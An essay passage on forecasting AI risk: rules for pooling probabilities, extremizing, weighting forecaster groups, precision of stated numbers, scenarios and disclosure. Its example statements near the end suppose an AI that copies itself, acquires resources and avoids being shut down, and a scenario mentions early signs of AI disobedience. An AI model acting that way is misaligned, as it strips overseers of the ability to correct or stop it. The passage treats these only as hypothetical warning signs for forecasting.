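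All of this concerns questions that resolve within months, or a couple of years at most. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, but its human forecasts are little more than two years old, so none of the long-range questions can have resolved. Developers can test an AI on past events only if it doesn't know what happened. Testing a ten-year forecast this way would require a capable model with no knowledge of the past decade.

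Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement suggests that the systems reason much as superforecasters do, but both underestimated AI progress. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI to adopt the views of people with short timelines doesn't fix this, because the AI just gives higher numbers on every question about AI without working out what those views would imply for each one.

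## Combining forecasters who disagree

Combining several forecasters' probabilities into one requires choosing a rule, and when the probabilities are small, that choice can change the result several-fold.

Suppose five people put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2% and the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 12.6%. A third common rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each of the n forecasts into odds, multiplies them together and takes the nth root:

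pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

This gives odds of 0.030, or a probability of 2.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

| Forecasts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Lowest changed to one in a million | 2% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Highest changed to 90% | 2% | 4.4% | 20.6% |

The 50% forecast alone contributes 10 of the arithmetic mean's 12.6 points, so the mean barely changes if the lowest forecast is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean changes a lot, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. Using it on the XPT's forecasts for AI-caused extinction therefore requires replacing the 4% of forecasts that were exactly zero with a positive number. Choosing 0.01% instead of one in a billion raises the pooled odds by a factor of about 1.6.

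### Why the forecasters differ

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine a pair of forecasts depends on why they disagree. Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one case is real. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both cities are equally likely to be meant, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Similarly, a reader who thinks that either Carlsmith's 5% or Soares's 77% is about right, but has no idea which, should say 41%.

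The geometric mean works better than the arithmetic mean if everyone is estimating the same number with some random error. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, and half the forecasters say 1%, which is ten times too high, while the other half say 0.01%, which is ten times too low. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5%, five times too high, while the geometric mean is 0.1%.

All three rules fail when forecasters have found separate evidence. Suppose two people start from a probability of 1% and each independently discovers something that raises it to 5%. Someone who knew both discoveries should go higher than either of them. If π is the shared starting probability, the formula is

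pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π,

which gives about 22%. If both people had simply read the same report, the answer would be 5%. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can get both right. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give a more extreme example. Two experts each see one random bit, and an event happens if the bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, but together they know the answer.

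Disagreement about AI extinction seems to come more from different views of the future than from random error. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration, for example, differed by centuries about when AI would displace humans. This is a reason to use the arithmetic mean when deciding how much to spend on prevention, provided the person deciding thinks each view deserves the weight the mean gives it. The median better describes what a typical forecaster thinks.

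### What each rule preserves

*Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, a total of 97.5%. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives each a third. Forecasters can rescale the geometric results to total 100%, but the probability of the first event then depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

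With the geometric mean of the odds, forecasters get the same answer whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of disaster at 1% and 10%, and both agree that a new finding is ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 25% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 37% if they pool first and 31% if they update first.

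A good reply is that the finding should increase a reader's trust in the forecaster who said 10%, because that forecaster thought it more likely in the first place. Probability theory requires raising that forecaster's weight from 50% to 64%, which brings the 31% up to 37%. The order then doesn't matter for the arithmetic mean either, as long as someone keeps adjusting the weights.

### Tests on resolved questions

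The geometric mean of odds has mostly done better in tests. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median for forecasts of geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people.

On 899 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds did better than the median or the arithmetic mean. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average logarithmic loss was 0.370, compared with 0.381 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. Weighting by recency helped more than changing the rule, reducing the arithmetic mean's loss from 0.439 to 0.392. But the data included no forecasts below 1%, so they can't show which rule is best when forecasters disagree about whether a risk is 0.1% or one in a million.

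*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also prefers averaging log odds, here to combine repeated runs of an AI forecaster, but describes the preference as "empirical, not formal". Averaging log odds limits the damage from a failed run. If four runs give 95% and a fifth gets stuck at 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the log odds gives 91%. A forecast near 50% often reflects ignorance, so the more extreme forecast is often the better informed one. This is much less clear when one person gives 1% and another gives one in a billion.

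### Extremizing

Pooled forecasts of ordinary events are often too cautious. Researchers correct for this by *extremizing*, which usually means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. This moves the probability away from 50%. With a power of 2.5, for example, 70% becomes 89%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why it helps to move an averaged forecast closer to 0% or 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, errors can push a forecast down much further than up, so the arithmetic mean ends up too low. Forecasters also keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. If many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

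Baron and colleagues tested the idea on about 80 questions from a geopolitical tournament. The best power for the arithmetic mean was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, which avoids the first problem, the best powers were 1.78 and 2.34. The self-rated experts' forecasts probably needed less correction because these people thought they were missing less information.

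Extremizing the five extinction forecasts would lower their geometric mean from 2.9% to 0.5% with a power of 1.5, and to 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,600, with a power of 2.5. The estimate would fall without any new evidence that the risk is low, because the formula treats 2.9% as too close to 50% and moves it toward zero.

Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% makes sense only if people who lack information shift towards 50%, as Baron and colleagues assume. On extinction, they may well shift towards a very low base rate instead. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) defines extremizing as moving away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so by this definition a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, though it is closer to 50%.

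If the five forecasters all started from 0.1% and then found separate reasons to worry, the correction should raise their pooled forecast of 2.9%. Increasing its distance from 0.1% by half, measured in log odds, gives 14%. The same five forecasts and the same strength of correction can therefore give either 0.5% or 14%, depending on where the forecasters started, which nobody knows.

Neyman and Roughgarden find that the benefit of extremizing depends on knowing the starting estimate. They assume that each additional expert adds less information than the last. With five experts, averaging then achieves at least 34% of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could make over the starting estimate. Extremizing away from a known starting estimate raises this minimum to 41%. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the experts' information overlaps, and is zero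 if they all know the same things.

The Metaculus results fit this. Extremizing away from 50% reduced the loss from 0.370 to 0.350, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved yes, reduced it to 0.340. A site with hundreds of resolved questions can estimate that share in advance, though not exactly. There is no such figure for AI-caused extinction, so it is safer not to extremize.

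### Pooling whole timelines

With timelines, there is a further choice between averaging the probabilities for each year and averaging the dates. Here are two invented forecasters.

| AGI by the end of | Nora | Omar | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 2% | 13.5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 2035 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 2040 | 90% | 16% | 53% |
| 2048 | 96% | 25% | 60.5% |
| 2070 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

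Nora's median date for AGI is 2030 and Omar's is 2070. Averaging the dates gives a median of 2050, while averaging the probabilities gives about 2038. Nora gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2028, and Omar gives the same chance by 2048. Those dates average to 2038, so averaging dates gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2038, while averaging probabilities gives about 50%.

Averaging dates works well when forecasters agree on how AI will develop and differ only on how fast. But if Nora thinks today's methods are enough for AGI and Omar thinks they lack something important, one of them is roughly right, and neither would defend the average date of 2050. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities, which gives a government that needs two years to prepare a much better idea of the danger of waiting.

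*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar difference between arithmetic pooling, which tends to preserve disagreement, and geometric pooling, which emphasises the outcomes that everyone considers plausible and so usually gives a narrower result. For Nora and Omar, geometric pooling would favour the middle years, which neither considers especially likely.

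People who answer "never" give no date to average, and dropping them makes the group's forecast too early. Suppose Petra joins and says AGI will never arrive. Leaving her out keeps the pooled median at 2038. Counting her as 0% in every year lowers the average probability to 18% by 2030 and 49% by 2070, so the median moves to just after 2070. The organiser could also take the median of the three answers, treating "never" as later than any year, which gives 2070. Most people who doubt that AGI will arrive are less certain than Petra, so a survey should ask for the chance that it never does, rather than requiring a date.

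### Whom to count

In the XPT, experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 1.7% with the arithmetic mean and 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds. Choosing whose forecasts to use matters more here than choosing how to average them, because the experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'.

Specialists in AI risk know the arguments and the technology best, but they are also people who found the subject worth studying. Suppose 1,000 people examine the case for worrying about AI and 100 find it convincing. If half of those 100 enter the field, along with 2% of the other 900, the field will have 50 convinced members and 18 unconvinced ones. A survey would find 74% of specialists convinced, compared with 10% of everyone who examined the case. The specialists could still be right, because those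 who didn't enter the field may have lost interest before understanding the argument, but the percentage alone can't show whether they are.

Superforecasters earned their title through accuracy rather than an interest in AI. An AI takeover would also involve governments, armies and companies, and machine-learning researchers may know no more about these than superforecasters do. But superforecasters usually rely on base rates, which may serve them badly on AGI. Those without technical knowledge may also struggle to tell a real advance from publicity.

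Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal measurements, which can put them months ahead of everyone else. But their forecasts of AGI may be biased towards early dates, because they may own shares that rise in value if investors expect AGI soon, and because people who expect it soon are more likely to take such jobs. They could also have an interest in understating the danger, since admitting to a large risk invites regulation. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Outsiders can still use what staff know by asking for measurements and specific observations, and giving less weight to the dates staff predict.

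Averaging all the forecasters together still means choosing how much weight to give each group. LEAP's experts outnumber its superforecasters by at least five to one, so a simple average would give the experts at least five-sixths of the weight. The weights would then depend on whom the institute recruited rather than on how much each group knows.

Track records could supply better weights. In principle, whenever a question resolves, each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If two forecasters start with equal weights and give the outcome 40% and 20%, their weights become 67% and 33%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes simple methods, such as plain averaging, from weighted ones, which need data on past performance.

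For a fair comparison, the forecasters must have answered the same questions at about the same time, because a later forecast can use more information. The outcomes must also be reasonably independent, or one surprise about language models could determine all the weights. Skill on the resolved questions must also carry over to the unresolved one. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks and company revenue probably helps predict who will be right about an Automated Coder. Given the XPT's results, there is little basis for weighting forecasts of extinction this way.

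Baron and colleagues got better forecasts by giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert on each question. This worked for elections and wars, where the researchers could check the results. On AI risk, both people who are convinced of the danger and people who dismiss it may rate themselves highly.

### Independent impressions and deference

A forecaster's *independent impression* is what they would believe based only on their own reading of the evidence. Their *all-things-considered forecast* also takes other people's views into account. The all-things-considered forecast is usually the better guide to action, but pooling several of them can count the same evidence more than once.

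Suppose Ruth has studied AI risk closely and puts it at 20%. Four colleagues have independent impressions of 2%, but each respects her work and moves halfway towards her, to 11%. The five published forecasts average 12.8%, while the five independent impressions average 5.6%. Ruth's estimate has 60% of the weight in the published average, though she is only one of five forecasters. If she finds a mistake and cuts her estimate to 2%, her colleagues will stay at 11% until they notice.

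Giving Ruth 60% of the weight might be right, since she has done the most work. But it is an error to report the four forecasts of 11% as independent confirmations that the risk is above 10%. Published timelines can be double-counted in the same way. Anyone who averages the AI Futures Project's dates with those in *My AI Opinions*, which mostly defers to it, is largely counting the project twice. Extremizing would make the error worse, because it assumes the forecasters have separate information.

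The case for deferring to others is partly mathematical. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* explains, the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. For the five extinction forecasts at the start, the individual scores average 0.052 if humanity survives, while their mean forecast scores 0.016 (lower is better). If humanity doesn't survive, the figures are 0.80 and 0.76. A forecaster with no reason to think they are more accurate than the rest should therefore expect to improve their score by adopting the average. Other people may also know things that they can't easily explain or aren't allowed to publish.

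Deference creates problems for the group, though. If everyone moves towards the consensus before publishing, the published forecasts barely reflect new evidence, and forecasters seem to agree more than they do. A forecaster also has to decide whom to defer to, which again means choosing between specialists, superforecasters and company staff. And a consensus can be wrong in one direction, as LEAP's was on AI benchmarks.

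Forecasters can avoid most of this by publishing both their independent impression and their all-things-considered figure, and naming the people who influenced the second. An organiser can then pool the independent impressions, and a reader who trusts a particular forecaster can use that person's all-things-considered figure. The XPT came close to collecting both by taking forecasts before and after discussion, but participants shared background material, so even their first forecasts weren't fully independent.

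## How much detail to give when stating a probability

The right amount of detail depends first on what the listener might do with the number. In a comment on a post by Marcus, a doctoral researcher in AI risk assessment recommends starting with decision thresholds, because people only really care about the probability of doom as it relates to specific decisions.

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction r of a loss L. It is worth buying if the probability p of the loss satisfies

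p > C / (r × L).

If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss, the threshold for taking it is a 1% probability of that loss. Moving the estimate from 10% to 20% then doesn't affect the decision, while moving it from 0.1% to 3% reverses it.

Other responses grow with the risk. Suppose every $7 billion a government spends on safety research halves the remaining chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The government should keep spending until the remaining risk is about 0.01%, since another $7 billion would then prevent only $5 billion of expected loss.

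| Estimated risk | Precaution worth buying above 1% | Research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Don't buy | $23 billion |
| 3% | Buy | $58 billion |
| 10% | Buy | $70 billion |
| 20% | Buy | $77 billion |

In this invented case, every doubling of the estimate adds $7 billion to the budget. Going from 10% to 20% now changes the budget, though going from 0.1% to 3% still changes it about five times as much. Neither decision requires knowing whether the risk is 10% or 10.4%.

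The same reasoning applies to dates. Sarma and colleagues write that it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for someone deciding whether to prepare at all. But they also warn that many preparations they recommend would come too late on the shortest timelines, so the difference should matter a lot to an agency that needs three years to train inspectors.

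Forecasters often don't know how likely a risk must be before their listeners would act on it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions, because they weigh security and innovation differently. A forecaster who calls a risk "negligible" has decided for both of them that it is too small to matter.

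### Words and rounded numbers

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to show the harm vague wording can do.

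Probabilities expressed in words are also ambiguous in writing about AI. Zvi calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "realistic possibility" means roughly 40–50% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. Zvi probably wasn't using that scale, but a reader who knows it could take his words to mean either range.

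The event being forecast can be just as vague. Eli Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Adding a percentage wouldn't have made clear which one Lifland meant.

Friedman and colleagues tested a common defence of vague language, that people can't judge political events finely enough to justify exact numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They divided the 0–100% scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and measured how much the Brier score worsened. With seven equal bands, for example, any forecast from 0% to 14% became about 7%.

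| Number of bands | Comparable wording | Median increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Median increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three | Low, moderate or high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two | "We judge that…" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases look large partly because their scores were so good. Their median Brier score was 0.032, so a 10% increase is only about 0.003. Rounding still discarded the most information from the most accurate forecasters.

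The study better supports distinguishing 70% from 80% than 71% from 72%, since about three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, so the results can't show how much precision makes sense in forecasts for 2060.

The results for low probabilities matter most for forecasts of extinction. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but the published figures clearly support this only for superforecasters. Rounding their lowest forecasts to 7% made their scores 32% worse at the median. When the researchers rounded everyone's lowest forecasts the same way, the median Brier score improved by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Rounding probably helped because many people had been too confident that something wouldn't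 happen.

The exact digits of a tiny probability deserve little trust when the forecaster lacks a strong track record. But seven equal bands are much too coarse for AI risk, because they would round both the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% to 7%. Bands based on powers of ten would separate the two estimates.

Numerical probabilities also affect the people who use them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Critics of numbers tend to fear the opposite. But using numbers in their own estimates made the professionals more overconfident, particularly those who were less accurate. Officials may therefore do well to ask others for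 numerical probabilities while treating their own with caution.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they call such estimates "pseudo-quantification". They accept that waiting for concrete evidence could mean acting too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't worry much about alien invasions.

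The objection to overly precise probabilities applies to forecasts of rare, unique or distant events that don't come from a purely physical system. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no physical laws or past cases to calculate from, so a decimal point can make their opinions look like measurements.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, offers one reply. According to a summary posted with it, stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress. This is a good argument for numerical forecasts of benchmarks or revenue, but a weaker one for forecasts of extinction, because short-run accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to views on existential risk.

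A stronger reply is that uncertainty doesn't favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. He added that the same uncertainty doesn't prove restrictions are right.

The comparison with aliens also depends on a probability. Governments can reasonably ignore an alien invasion because there is no sign that one is coming, whereas companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people. Anyone who treats the two differently for this reason is roughly estimating their relative likelihood, even without stating a number.

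Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case when they recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, which Englander readily accepted. A law that makes sense at a 10% risk but not at 5% depends on a distinction nobody can reliably draw. One that makes sense at any risk above 0.5% is easier to defend, though some informed people put the risk lower than that and would still have grounds to oppose it.

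### Ranges and scenarios

Some philosophers think a person with poor evidence should have a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 20%, instead of a single one. They call this an *imprecise credence*. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to a bent coin they have never tossed. With sets, they could show that they know less about the bent coin by giving it perhaps 20–80% and the other coin exactly 50%.

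Giving a set of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%, makes some decisions harder. If a precaution is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.5%, every probability in the set favours it. If the threshold is 5%, some probabilities fall below it and others above, so the person needs another rule to decide. Always using the highest probability would let people justify almost any precaution by widening their range.

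In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described a further problem. Suppose a woman's range for some event is 10% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets in turn:

- The first costs her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't.
- The second pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't.

The first is a good bet only if the probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Her range extends below 40% and above 60%, so it allows her to refuse both bets, even though taking both would earn her $5 whatever happened. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

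Defenders of imprecise credences reply that a person offered the two bets should consider them together. That works if she knows both are coming. Governments make decisions about AI over many years and through separate agencies, so they will often have to consider one bet at a time.

A forecaster can avoid this by giving a single best estimate for immediate decisions and a range to show how far new evidence might move it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss, so the threshold is 5%. Two forecasters both say 10%. The first doesn't expect to learn anything more. The second expects a study to move her estimate to either 1% or 19%, with equal chances. Buying now has an expected gain of $1 billion for both. But if the second can safely wait for the study and buy only if it points to 19%, her expected gain is

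0.5 × (0.19 × $20 billion − $1 billion) = $1.4 billion.

It is worth up to $400 million to her to see the study first, which the bare figure of 10% would never reveal.

A range is useful only if the forecaster explains what it covers. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% came from his low and high values for the premises, while his range of 1% to 10% covered how his estimate varied with his mood. According to the AI Futures Project, in December 2025 Lifland gave a range of mid-2027 to 2085 for the arrival of AI that can take over a company's coding, with a 10% chance on each side of the range.

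Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and their report suggests treating AGI the same way. Officials would also decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Large language models wrote the first drafts of the report, and people directed and checked the work.

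This approach reduces the need for precise probabilities, but planners still need rough ones. They look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. An alien invasion would be consequential and challenging, so planners can exclude it only by judging how likely it is. They also need rough probabilities to divide a limited budget among the scenarios they keep. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic scenario can be used to defend almost any amount of spending.

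Some decisions hardly depend on long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite simulations in which policymakers could acceptably replace long-run forecasts with short-run ones, provided they could still adjust their decisions as new data arrived. For example, a government might expand unemployment insurance when job losses begin, if it has already built the system to do it. Waiting is a poor plan for a permanent loss of control over AI, because the government couldn't adjust anything afterwards.

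### What a story adds

Karger and colleagues observe that probabilities alone persuade few people, because people also want an explanation of what the numbers mean. A scenario can provide that explanation, but each added detail makes the scenario as a whole less likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will take over AI research by 2032. She then writes a story in which an American company gets there first (80% likely, given the takeover), foreign spies steal the system (50%, given both), and the company hides the first signs of disobedience (50%, given all three). The complete story has a probability of

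0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%.

If the spies never come, the story is wrong, but her 50% forecast could still be right.

Details can also make a story *seem* more likely. In experiments published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% of respondents chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

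Some of them may have understood "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. That can't explain the result of another experiment, in which professional forecasters each saw only one statement. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The average was 0.14% for the first group and 0.47% for the second.

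The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first may not have considered. A story, like a list of causes, can therefore correct an estimate that was too low. But anyone persuaded by the Polish story should raise their probability of a break for any reason to at least the probability they give the story. Readers of an AI scenario can estimate the probability of the broad event before and after reading, and check that they never give the full scenario a higher probability than the broad event. It may also help to imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain each event. Tversky and Kahneman found that a similar rewording greatly reduced errors on a question about heart attacks.

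*AI 2027* shows how readers can mistake a detailed scenario for the forecast behind it. Many took the authors' most likely year for their median, but Lifland's median for AI that could take over coding was 2030. This confusion made the change look larger when the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025. Sarma and colleagues say Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030, but they seem to be comparing the scenario's most likely year with a later median.

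In January 2026, the project clarified how its forecasts had changed. A chart of early, middle and late dates at the top of the original story might have prevented some of the confusion. But the story's detail also gave graders dozens of specific claims to check. A short statement that AGI would probably arrive around 2030 would have given them nothing to grade by the end of 2025.

### Reasons to say less

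Forecasters sometimes have good reasons to keep a number or an argument to themselves. One is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company will build some dangerous system by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability f attracts investment that raises the chance to 20% + f/2. A published forecast of 20% would make the real chance 30%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication satisfies

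f = 0.2 + f/2,

which gives 40%. The forecaster would then be right, but would also have doubled the danger. If publication led to precautions instead, and the chance was 50% − f/2, the correct forecast would be 33%, and publishing it would have made the world safer.

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as a real example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became an industry target, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies feared falling behind. Forecasts of early AGI could have the same effect on AI companies, but they could also help governments and safety researchers plan. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The leading companies already track their own progress closely, so outside forecasts probably influence investors and governments more than they influence the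 companies.

Karger and colleagues think it would be reckless to hold a public contest on which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to cause maximum harm. They suggest that intelligence agencies might hold one in secret, but only if the benefit of developing countermeasures outweighed the risk of a leak.

Karger and colleagues reject both extremes on research into catastrophic risks. Allowing everything would eventually help someone do great harm, while banning anything that an authority can imagine a criminal using would block almost all research. In their example, two groups share the same values but disagree about how often open debate would lead to catastrophe. One group thinks it would happen in 1 case out of 1,000, and the other thinks 999. If both would switch sides at 10 in 1,000, or 1%, they only need to settle whether the true figure is above or below that. Karger and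 colleagues would normally favour openness, but would slow down when leading scientists raise an alarm, as they say scientists have about engineered pandemics.

Too much technical detail can also distract from the decision. Lifland and Zvi differ slightly on the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They could argue for months about research taste and the bend in METR's trend line, but both already think the world needs more time to prepare. Zvi recommends the AI Futures Project's full analysis only to people who care a lot about such details. Kokotajlo thinks a model this detailed suits only people who have already considered simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts expect it.

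The main argument against withholding the details is that nobody can correct reasoning they can't see. titotal could check the AI 2027 timeline model because its code was public. By contrast, when Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that some private information had pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines, readers couldn't check whether it justified the change.

A forecaster can often publish the argument without the dangerous part, or let independent reviewers see everything and report their conclusions, as Anthropic did with METR. Limiting disclosure in these ways is a reasonable compromise for trade secrets and essential for information about pathogens. If the only worry is that the public will misunderstand, a short summary with a link to the full reasoning is better than withholding the reasoning.

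### Rewriting "my p(doom) is 10%"

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" leaves out what counts as doom, when it might happen and what they assume people will do about it. The three invented statements below come from one forecaster with a single set of beliefs.

A colleague needs enough detail to find the source of a disagreement and to avoid counting other people's opinions twice:

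> "I give a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from humanity by the end of 2060. Extinction accounts for 4 of those 10 percentage points. I think a serious international slowdown is 40% likely, and my estimate is 4% with one and 14% without. My own reading of the arguments gives 15%, but I lowered that to 10% because several good forecasters are much lower. I'm 80% confident that my estimate will be between 3% and 25% two years from now. I give a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, independent testers will find an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they do, I'll raise my estimate to 20%, and if they don't, I'll lower it to 7.5%."

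A policymaker needs to know whether the uncertainty affects the decision, here whether to pay for independent safety tests:

> "By your department's figures, the testing programme is worth its cost if there's more than a 1% chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control by 2060. I think the chance is about 10%, allowing for what governments are likely to do. This is a judgement based on the arguments and the pace of AI progress, not a measured rate. New evidence could easily move me to 3% or 25%, but the programme would be worth funding at either figure. Some serious forecasters say less than 1%, and if you find them more convincing, the programme isn't worth funding on these grounds. I'd go up to 20% if testers found an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they haven't found one by the end of 2028, I'll go down to 7.5%."

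A general reader needs plain words and a fair idea of how much people disagree:

> "I think there's about a 1 in 10 chance that by 2060 AI will have taken control from people for good, possibly by killing everyone. I'm assuming that governments will do something to prevent it, but maybe not enough. This is my best judgement, because nobody can measure this risk the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire. Some people who have studied the question say less than 1 in 100, and others say more than 1 in 2. In a couple of years I might say 1 in 30 or 1 in 4. I'd be more worried if independent testers found an AI that could copy itself, get hold of money and computers, and stop people from switching it off. I'd be less worried if they kept looking for the next two years and didn't find one."
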